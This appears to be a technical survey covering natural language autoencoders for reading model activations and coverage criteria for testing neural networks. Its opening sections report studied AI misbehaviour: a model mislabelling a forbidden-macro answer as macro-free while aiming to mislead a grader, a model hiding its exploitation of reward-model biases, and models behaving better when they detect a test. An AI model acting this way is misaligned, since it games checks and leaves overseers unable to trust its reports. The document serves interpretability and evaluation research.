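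A question may suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

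Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, prefer a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them, at most a few hundred words long.
2. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the original activations.
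3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate copies, and also adjusts the reconstructor to make better copies.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 - E/V, where E is the average squared error of the copies and V is the error from always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 means the copies are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. Initial training on summaries of the text brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

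This training does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false statements about the text the model was reading. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several points in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also objects in its title that a description may single out an activation without explaining why the model acted as it did.

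One experiment suggests that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. Given a line of verse about a man grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 would finish the couplet with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

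The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, is a simpler way to get words out of activations. It uses one matrix per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor results. In results they describe as preliminary, the new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

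### Use in model evaluations

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

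In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in a program) after being told not to, and labelled its answer as macro-free. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

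Evaluators particularly want to know whether a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave better during a test than in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on safety tests partly because it could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

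Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random points in each Opus 4.6 reply and flagged the reply if the description of any point mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method flagged fewer replies than the number that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 points covered so little of each long reply. The figures are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

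The same researchers compared several tools on a model with a known hidden flaw. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the program that scores answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, like the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. When a natural language autoencoder read activations two-thirds of the way through the model, its explanations mentioned specific biases but not their common cause. Explanations from one that read activations just before the midpoint mentioned both.

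Two leading interpretability teams have shifted towards practical work of this kind. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

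Lindsey also says this work is urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on released models already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

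## Measuring which neuron activations a test suite reaches

A tester can judge a test suite from activation values without knowing what any neuron has learned to detect. The tester runs every input, records each neuron's value and measures how much of the network's possible activity the suite has reached. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies of this kind of testing, the earliest from 2017. Researchers use these coverage figures to judge how thorough a suite is, to guide the generation of new inputs, and to decide which unlabelled inputs are worth labelling.

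### Neuron coverage

The simplest measure is neuron coverage, from *DeepXplore*. For a test suite T and a threshold t:

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose value exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

It requires one run of the network per input, one comparison per neuron, and no training data. The only setting is t, for which Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. (Their printed formula has "for all" inputs where it should have "at least one", but the text makes the meaning clear.)

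In the comparator network with t = 0, T1 and T2 alone reach 100% coverage but don't reveal the wrong bias. With t = 0.5, all four tests together reach 50%, because neither a2 nor b2 ever exceeds 0.5. With t = 1, they reach 25%.

The case for neuron coverage is that different neurons respond to different features, so a suite that activates more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues checked this on LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Activations therefore reflect differences between inputs, at least when the differences are as large as those between digits.

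Pei and colleagues also illustrate a weakness of neuron coverage with an imagined network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. The network mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for noses and for the colour red are active together. An ordinary face and a red car would cover the two neurons separately, so neuron coverage does not require a picture of a clown. Nor does it require an input that activates all four of the comparator network's neurons at once, as (0.7, 0.6) does. Sun and colleagues prove that neuron coverage is weaker than one of their own criteria, which link neurons in neighbouring layers.

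For some networks, Pei and colleagues rescale the values before applying the threshold, so that for each input the lowest value in a layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) objects that the same scaled value then means different things for different inputs. The comparator network is an extreme case, because each layer has only two neurons and scaling always turns their values into a 0 and a 1. For example, b1's value of 0.2 on T4 becomes 1, while a2's value of 0.5 on T1 becomes 0.

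### Saturation

A coverage measure is saturated when it is near its maximum and no longer distinguishes one test suite from another. Neuron coverage often saturates after a handful of inputs. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, report that Sun and colleagues got close to 100% with 25 random inputs. Sekhon and Fleming themselves reached 100% with two inputs on LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, using a threshold of 0. They then found many more inputs that appeared to cause errors, but none could raise coverage because it was already at 100%.

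How soon this happens depends heavily on the threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the neuron coverage of standard test sets of 7,386 to 10,000 images on networks including ResNet20, which classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

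| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% |

On the same images, ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the four networks at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" is therefore meaningful only with a stated threshold.

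Even figures with the same threshold may not be comparable. At 0.75, Pei and colleagues report 57.7% for LeNet-1 on the full set of test digits, more than twice the figure in the table. The two teams trained their networks separately and may have counted different neurons. Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, whereas the percentages in the table fit a total of 42, the number left after excluding the ten outputs. Sekhon and Fleming give an average of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three LeNet networks, at a reported threshold of 0. Pei and colleagues' figures at 0.75 have exactly the same average, so one of the thresholds may be wrong.

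Coverage can also stall well below 100%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, started with 10,000 test digits, which gave 42.73% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5. They then added five batches of 1,000 adversarial examples, using a different attack for each batch. Coverage was 43.03% after four batches and 45.45% after the fifth. The remaining neurons may be unable to exceed 0.5 on any realistic input, but the coverage figure alone is not enough to tell.

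### The DeepGauge measures

Ma and colleagues blame much of the trouble on using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons' values are always too small to exceed 0.75, while others exceed it on nearly every input. Three of the *DeepGauge* measures therefore compare each neuron's value with its own lowest and highest values, which the tester records by first running all the training data through the network. A fourth measure ranks the neurons in a layer against each other and needs no training data.

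In the formulas below, N is the number of neurons, U is the number that at least one test pushes above their highest training value, and L is the number that at least one test pushes below their lowest.

| Measure | What counts as covered | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | One of k equal sections of a neuron's training range, if a test puts the neuron's value there | Sections covered / (k·N) |
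| Boundary coverage | The region above or below a neuron's training range | (U + L) / (2·N) |
| Strong activation coverage | The region above the range only | U / N |
| Top-k coverage | A neuron that is among the k most active in its layer for at least one test | Neurons covered / N |

**k-multisection coverage.** The comparator network has no training data, but we can use the lowest and highest values its neurons can have. With k = 4, there are 16 sections. Tests T1 to T4 reach nine of them, or 56%:

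| Neuron | Range | Width of a section | Values in T1 to T4 | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0.45 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| a2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| b1 | 0 to 1.25 | 0.3125 | 1.25, 0.25, 0, 0.2 | 1 and 4 |
| b2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.375 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |

The failing input (0.7, 0.6) would add the third sections of a2 and b1, bringing the total to 11. Trying to cover these sections could therefore lead a tester to the fault, but the input (0.8, 0.5) covers the same two sections, and the network answers it correctly. A tester who tried (0.8, 0.5) first would have no reason to try (0.7, 0.6) afterwards. If the tester also adds (0.6, 0), (1, 0.7) and (1, 1), coverage reaches 100% and all eight tests pass, even though the fault is still there.

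**Boundary and strong activation coverage.** These criteria measure whether tests produce values that the training data never did. If T1 to T4 were the training data, the highest values would be 1 for a1, 0.5 for a2, 1.25 for b1 and 0.5 for b2. The failing input raises a2 to 0.8 and b2 to 0.7, so strong activation coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and boundary coverage is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

Neither figure can go higher, because no ReLU neuron can fall below 0, and a1 and b1 have already reached their maximum values. The input (1, 1), which the network handles correctly, would give the same two percentages. Ma and colleagues also noticed the effect of ReLU in real networks, where strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage.

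Low figures are normal for these two measures. On the standard test sets, Usman and colleagues found boundary coverage between 0.6% and 5.6%, which they attribute to the test data closely resembling the training data. A low figure therefore suggests that the suite contains few unusual inputs, but inputs that the network will never receive in use could also raise the figure.

**Top-k coverage.** With k = 1, T1 makes a1 and b1 the most active neurons in their layers, and T2 does the same for a2 and b2, so the two tests again reach 100% coverage. With k = 2, any single test would reach 100%, because each layer has only two neurons.

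Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of top neurons across all layers. This count has no fixed maximum that a tester could realistically aim for. With k = 1, the 10,000 test digits gave 76 patterns on LeNet-1. On two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns. Nearly every photograph had its own pattern, so the count was little more than the number of photographs.

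To test the measures, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the original test images. Neuron coverage barely changed at any of four thresholds. On ResNet-50, boundary coverage rose from 4.1% to 11.5% with one attack but only to 4.7% with another that changes the images less. Each attack doubled the number of test images, so some of the increases might have occurred with any extra images. But both enlarged suites were the same size, so boundary coverage evidently responds much more to some adversarial examples than to others.

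### Choosing thresholds and k

Papers that propose coverage measures offer little advice on their settings. A threshold of 0 has a clear meaning in a ReLU network, because a neuron at 0 passes nothing on, but coverage at that threshold saturates quickly. At higher thresholds, coverage depends on the scale of each neuron's values. The rescaling of a2 described earlier changes no output of the comparator network, but it makes a2 exceed 0.5, which raises neuron coverage at that threshold from 50% to 75%. The k-multisection coverage stays the same, because the neuron's range grows with its values. A tester who wants a threshold above 0 would do better to give each neuron its own, such as the value it exceeds on a tenth of the training data.

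For k-multisection coverage, k should be well below the number of tests. Each test can put a neuron's output in only one section, so a suite of M tests can cover at most a fraction M/k of the sections. With k = 10,000, the 5,000 photographs that Ma and colleagues used could cover at most 50% of the sections, and they covered 13.5% on VGG-19. If k is too small, the measure saturates. Usman and colleagues measured 98.8% coverage for ResNet20 with k = 10 and 71.2% with k = 1,000. A large k also takes more memory. ResNet-50 has about 94,000 neurons, so k = 10,000 produces about 940 million sections.

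Boundary coverage requires choosing how far outside the training range a value must fall to count. Ma and colleagues widened the range at both ends. On LeNet-1, this reduced the coverage of the original test set from 43.3% to 17.3% when they widened it by half a standard deviation, and to 8.7% when they widened it by a whole one. Some widening is sensible because the ends of the range may depend on one unusual training image.

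A tester can check any setting by measuring coverage on growing samples of the available data, say 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. If coverage stops rising after 25 inputs, the setting cannot help anyone judge a suite of 10,000. The tester should choose the settings using data reserved for this purpose, then keep them fixed when comparing suites. Recording how many tests cover each item, as the tool by Usman and colleagues does, also helps, because one test that puts a neuron in a section gives little information about the other inputs that would put it there.

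### Surprise adequacy

The *DeepGauge* measures treat each neuron separately, so they cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Surprise adequacy compares all the values at once. Kim and colleagues call the list of activation values for one input its activation trace, and they offer two ways to measure how far a new trace is from those of the training data.

Likelihood-based surprise estimates how common similar traces were in training. It places a small bell curve on every training trace and averages their heights at the new trace α(x):

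- f(x) = (1/n) · (sum of K(α(x) - α(xi)) over the n training inputs xi), where K is the bell curve
- LSA(x) = -log f(x)

The rarer the trace, the higher the surprise. Distance-based surprise works only for classifiers:

1. Find the closest training trace to which the network gives the same class as the new input. Call the distance A.
2. From that training trace, find the closest one in any other class. Call this distance B.
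3. Divide: DSA(x) = A/B.

A value well above 1 means the new input is much further from its own class than that class is from its neighbours. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range from 0 to an upper bound into n equal buckets and reports the share that contain at least one test. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets and set the upper bound for likelihood-based surprise by hand, at 2,000 for a digit reader and 5 for one of the driving networks. An upper bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily strange, and a picture of a traffic sign is of little use for testing a network that classifies animals.

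Suppose again that T1 to T4 are the comparator network's training data. The network wrongly gives no alarm at (0.7, 0.6). The closest trace without an alarm is T2, at a distance of 0.548, and the trace with an alarm that is closest to T2 is T4, at a distance of 0.840. The surprise is therefore 0.548/0.840 = 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.66 for (0.8, 0.5) and 2.06 for (1, 1), so the input the network gets wrong has a lower surprise than the two it gets right.

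The measure did better on real networks. Kim and colleagues sorted ordinary test images by surprise and found lower accuracy on the more surprising ones. They also used distance-based surprise to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. Depending on the attack, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 for digits and 0.72 to 0.93 for small photographs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In the last hidden layer of the digit network, likelihood-based surprise scored 0.38 for one attack, because those adversarial examples were less surprising than the ordinary images.

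The main drawback is that the tester has to store the traces of the training data and search them for every new input. Kim and colleagues could not compute the likelihood-based version for all neurons at once, so they used one layer and dropped the neurons whose values hardly varied. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that the distance-based version took over 12 hours to assess one test suite on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Measures that do not search the training data took a few minutes.

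### Neural coverage (NLC)

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier measures were wrong to treat each neuron as a separate unit, like a statement in a program. The neurons in a layer work together, and their values often rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues propose eight requirements for a coverage measure:

1. It uses the exact values of neurons instead of dividing them into categories such as active and inactive.
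2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It considers how the values in a whole layer are distributed.
4. It responds to how densely the values cluster, so that both common and rare behaviour count.
5. It can make use of the training data.
6. Graphics chips can compute it efficiently as operations on matrices.
7. Adding a new test takes little work, however many tests came before.
8. It has no settings for the user to choose.

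By their assessment, none of 12 earlier measures meets all eight requirements, and neuron coverage meets only the fifth, sixth and seventh. They designed neural coverage, or NLC, to meet all eight.

NLC is based on variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, so it is high when the tests produce widely spread values. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons, the tester arranges these numbers in an m by m matrix, with the variances on the diagonal. Then:

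- Layer score = (sum of the absolute values of all entries in the matrix) / m²
- NLC = sum of the layer scores

For T1 and T2 on the comparator network, a1 has a variance of 0.25. The value of a2 is the same in both tests, so its variance and its covariance with a1 are both 0. In the second layer, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0625 and the covariance is -0.125, which appears twice in the matrix. That gives NLC = 0.25/4 + (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0.125)/4 = 0.203.

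The tester does not have to start again when new tests arrive. If n old tests have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and p new ones have μ' and Σ', the combined matrix is:

(n·Σ + p·Σ')/(n + p) + n·p·(μ - μ')(μ - μ')ᵀ/(n + p)²

The amount of computation does not depend on the number of earlier tests, but the matrix grows with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 4,096 neurons needs a matrix with almost 17 million entries.

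The evidence for NLC comes partly from experiments in which Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which suites were more diverse. In one, the network judged whether film reviews were positive. The most diverse suite contained 17,500 real reviews. Two less diverse suites contained shuffled copies of 100 reviews, one with 17,500 texts and the other with 175,000. NLC rose by 1,280 points with the real reviews, 133 with the larger shuffled suite and 11 with the smaller one. They also tried ten other measures with a total of 26 settings. Only one setting put the suites in the expected order, and its lead of 25 buckets to 24 was within the normal variation between runs. Most of the others gave the larger shuffled suite the highest coverage.

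### What a coverage measure should guarantee

Kim, who led the work on surprise adequacy, later examined NLC with a different team. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it lacks three properties that testers rely on:

- **More tests never lower it.** If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then the coverage of Y is at least that of X.
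- **Order does not matter.** The same tests give the same figure in any sequence.
- **It has a maximum.** Testers can set a target and know how far away they are.

Measures that count covered items have the first two properties automatically, because a neuron or section that one test has covered stays covered. Their maximum is 100%, although some items may be impossible to reach, such as the regions below 0 in a ReLU network. Surprise coverage has a maximum only because the tester picks an upper bound.

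Variance has none of these guarantees. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests give a neuron values of 10 and -10, so its variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of 5 and -5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite may well be better. Similarly, on the comparator network, adding T3 to T1 and T2 raises NLC slightly, from 0.203 to 0.205, but T4 then lowers it to 0.157 and the failing input (0.7, 0.6) lowers it to 0.137.

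Yuan and colleagues were aware of this problem and updated the figure only when it increased, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 10 and -10 come first, the variance is 100 and stays there when the other two are added. If the tests with 5 and -5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding 10 and -10 raises it to 62.5. In the comparator network, a rule that keeps tests only when the total rises would discard the one input that reveals the fault.

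Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest NLC to see how much input order matters in practice. The largest drop ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% across three networks that classify small photographs, and from 7.46% to 10.42% across three ImageNet networks. A tester comparing two suites could easily mistake a difference of that size for a real difference between them.

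They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tried, so NLC gives little information about the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately. Adding up the matrix's entries also discards most of the information in it. A chain of correlated neurons and a single correlated pair can produce matrices with the same sum.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume that the values spread over. They acknowledge that it still lacks the three properties. It would also be 0 whenever one neuron in the layer never varies, as with a2 in T1 and T2, however much the others vary.

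Their other main objection is to the evidence. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a suite of real images is more diverse than one made from noisy copies of 100 images, and marked down every measure that didn't score it higher. But noise that a person hardly notices can change the activations considerably, so the copies may produce diverse activations. By one measure based on activations, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept nearly all the diversity of the full set, but copies of 100 similar images did not.

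Yuan and colleagues similarly assumed that ordinary test images reveal faults better than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants, copies of a network with mistakes deliberately added. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the altered ones 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

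Kim and colleagues propose comparing measures on a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one. Each suite is therefore at least as thorough as the one before, and the tester can see how strongly each measure responds to the added tests. Kim and colleagues also accept that NLC may be useful for guiding a program that generates inputs, where a higher score matters more than a clear stopping point.

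## Covering connections and paths between layers

Measures that treat neurons separately, or one layer at a time, do not record how one layer affects the next. In the comparator network, an active a1 should always make b1 active, but because of the wrong bias it sometimes doesn't. Researchers have therefore defined coverage for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, for longer chains of neurons, and for the whole network. Some are strict enough that full coverage would expose the comparator's fault, but the strictest are impractical for a network of realistic size.

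### Sign-sign coverage and its variants

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapt this idea to neural networks in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it from the previous layer as its conditions.

Take a connection from neuron p to neuron q in the next layer. Two tests give it sign-sign (SS) coverage if:

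- p is active in one test and inactive in the other;
- every other neuron in p's layer is active in both tests or inactive in both;
- q is active in one test and inactive in the other.

The SS coverage of a suite is the share of connections for which it contains at least one such pair of tests.

The comparator network has four connections between its hidden layers. T1 and T2 have the patterns 1110 and 0111, so a1 and b2 switch while a2 and b1 stay active. The two tests therefore cover one connection, a1 → b2. Adding T3 and T4 raises SS coverage to 4 out of 4, because T2 and T3 cover both connections from a2, and T3 and T4 cover a1 → b1. All four tests still pass despite the fault. T3 and T4 show that a1 can switch b1 on, but they miss the fault because a1 is 0.45 in T4, and the faulty b1 responds to any value above 0.25 when a2 is inactive.

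(A small convention matters here. The sum for b2 in T3 is exactly 0, which counts as inactive in the figures above. Sun and colleagues count it as active, and by their rule T1 to T4 cover only three connections. Adding (0.9, 0.5), which the network answers correctly, would cover the fourth.)

A neuron can also affect the next layer without switching on or off, so Sun and colleagues define three more criteria based on changes in value. The tester decides how large a change must be to count.

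| Criterion | Earlier neuron p | Later neuron q | Example for the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Switches, and no other neuron in its layer does | Switches | T1 and T2 cover a1 → b2 |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes value, and no neuron in its layer switches | Switches | T4 and (0.2, 0) cover a1 → b1 |
| Sign-value (SV) | Switches, and no other neuron in its layer does | Changes value without switching | T1 and T2 cover a1 → b1, as b1 falls from 1.25 to 0.25 |
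| Value-value (VV) | Changes value, and no neuron in its layer switches | Changes value without switching | T1 and (0.5, 0.1) cover a1 → b1, with the same fall in b1 |

The VS example exposes the fault, because the network misses the alarm at (0.2, 0). Any VS pair for this connection will expose it if the tester measures a1 after the ReLU. The value of a1 can then change only while a1 is active, and b1 has to be inactive in one of the two tests. The network always misses the alarm when a1 is active and b1 is inactive. If the tester instead measures the sum before the ReLU, as Sun and colleagues do in their examples, T2 and (0.2, 0.4) are enough to cover the connection, and both tests pass.

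Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit-reading networks. The tests reached SS coverage of 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. The shares were similar for VS and VV, and lower for SV, at 2.4% to 6.7%. They found most of the adversarial examples while testing the middle layers.

These figures are weak evidence for the criteria. For each pair, the program searched for a second input as close as possible to the first, which is also how people search for adversarial examples. On a network for small colour photographs, Sun and colleagues report that 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial, but that search started from a standard adversarial attack. The experiments show that many failures lie close to ordinary inputs, but not that covering connections finds more of them than an attack alone would.

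SS coverage is also hard to use on existing data. In a layer of hundreds of neurons, two ordinary images rarely differ in exactly one, so the tester usually has to construct the pairs. For the digit networks, each calculation took less than a second on a laptop, but there can be thousands of connections between two layers. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the ten connections with the largest weights into each neuron. For a layer of 98 neurons feeding a layer of 75, this reduces 7,350 connections to 750.

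### Combinations and paths

With combinatorial coverage, a tester counts how many of the possible on/off combinations the suite has produced for each group of t neurons in the same layer, instead of looking for pairs of tests. With t = 2, the comparator has one pair of neurons in each layer and four combinations per pair. T1 to T4 produce seven of the eight combinations, and (0.2, 0.4) produces the last one. All five tests pass, so full coverage of this kind can also miss the fault.

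A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million such combinations for t = 2, and about 1.3 billion for t = 3.

Path coverage is measured over neuron paths, which are chains of connected neurons through successive layers, with one neuron from each layer. Each neuron can be active or inactive, so a path of k neurons has 2^k states. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest version, which requires tests to cover every state of every path.

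The comparator has four paths of two neurons, with 16 states in total. One is infeasible, because b2 = ReLU(a2 - a1) cannot be active when a2 is inactive. T1 to T4 cover 12 of the 15 feasible states and leave these three:

- a1 active and b1 inactive
- a1 active and b2 active
- a2 active and b1 inactive

The input (0.35, 0.3) produces all three, and the network gives no alarm. Any suite that covers all 15 states would expose the fault, because an active a1 with an inactive b1 is always a missed alarm. The same four tests had reached 100% SS coverage, which requires only one demonstration that a1 can switch b1 and doesn't count the cases in which a1 is active and b1 stays inactive.

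With L hidden layers of n neurons each, there are n^L full-length paths, (2n)^L path states and 2^(nL) conceivable activation patterns for the whole network. The numbers soon get out of hand:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Connections between hidden layers | Full-length paths | Path states | Conceivable activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 8,000 | about 1 billion |
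| 5 | 100 | 40,000 | 10 billion | 320 billion | about 3 × 10^150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 million | 10^30 | about 10^33 | about 2 × 10^3010 |

Path coverage may not need a huge number of tests, because every test puts every path in some state. In the third network, a single test covers 10 billion of the 320 billion path states, or about 3%. The difficulty is keeping a record of all 320 billion. A tester can avoid this by using short paths, since the same network has only 160,000 states for paths of two neurons.

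### Activation patterns

An activation pattern gives the state of every neuron at once. Sun and colleagues use the name safety coverage for a criterion that requires one test per feasible pattern, and compare it to path coverage of an ordinary program. Of the comparator's 16 conceivable patterns, nine are feasible:

| Pattern (a1, a2, b1, b2) | Example | Answers for inputs with this pattern | Covered by |
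|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | (0.1, 0.2) | All correct | T3 |
| 0101 | (0.2, 0.4) | All correct | None |
| 0111 | (0, 1) | All correct | T2 |
| 1000 | (0.2, 0) | All wrong | None |
| 1010 | (0.45, 0) | All correct | T4 |
| 1100 | (0.35, 0.2) | All wrong | None |
| 1101 | (0.35, 0.3) | All wrong | None |
| 1110 | (1, 0) | All correct | T1 |
| 1111 | (0.9, 0.5) | Correct only if x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.125 | None |

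T1 to T4 cover four of the nine patterns, or 44%, which describes this suite much more fairly than 100% neuron coverage or 100% SS coverage. For three of the patterns, every input gives a wrong answer, so a suite with full pattern coverage is certain to expose the fault. Random testing could easily miss some of these patterns. Only one input in 128 has the pattern 1100, so 100 random tests would miss it almost half the time.

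One test per pattern still does not show how the network behaves throughout that pattern. Both (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.6) have the pattern 1111, but the network correctly raises an alarm for the first and misses one for the second. It fails on 2/7 of the inputs with this pattern. If a programmer had got the bias right but typed y = b1 - 1.2·b2 for the output, the network would be wrong only for some inputs in 1111, such as (0.9, 0.85). A tester who used (0.9, 0.5) for that pattern could then cover every feasible pattern and see every test pass.

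Infeasible patterns make coverage hard to interpret because the tester doesn't know how many patterns would count as 100%. A large share of the patterns may be infeasible. If a network has two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so a first layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 feasible patterns, rather than 2^100. This limit rules out far fewer patterns in image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A tester can check whether one pattern is feasible by solving a set of linear inequalities, but checking 10^150 patterns this way is impossible.

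### Neuron Path Coverage

Most paths have little influence on any one answer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, therefore look only at the neurons that contributed most. Their method, Neuron Path Coverage, has five steps:

1. Run a training input and take the score of the winning class. Distribute this score backwards, layer by layer, so that the relevance of the neurons in each layer adds up to the score. Neurons that supported the answer have positive relevance, and those that counted against it have negative relevance.
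2. In each layer, select the neurons with the highest relevance until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. The selected neurons form the critical decision path, which can include several neurons per layer.
3. Do this for all the training inputs, and sort the paths for each predicted class into k clusters of similar ones.
4. Merge each cluster into one abstract path, made up of the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of its paths.
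5. Compare each new test with the abstract paths for its predicted class, one layer at a time, and put each result into one of m equal buckets.

There are two ways to make the comparison in step 5. The structure-based version measures how far the paths overlap in a layer, by dividing the number of neurons in both paths by the number in at least one of them. The activation-based version finds the training input in the cluster with the most similar path, then measures the distance between the two inputs' activation values along the abstract path. In either case:

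Coverage = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × m)

The comparator network becomes a two-class example if y is the score for "alarm" and -y is the score for "no alarm". Suppose each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to each input's value times its weight, ignoring the bias. At (0.7, 0.6), the score for "no alarm" is 0.05. The relevance of b2 is 0.7 and that of b1 is -0.65. One layer back, a2 gets 0.22 and a1 gets -0.17. The critical path is therefore a2 and b2, the same as the path for T2.

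If T2 is in the training data, the structure-based version cannot distinguish the failing input from it. The activation-based version can, since a2 differs by 0.3 and b2 by 0.2. However, the network is right about (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.9), and these two inputs reach the same two buckets as the failing input. A suite that contained them would gain no coverage from adding the failing input.

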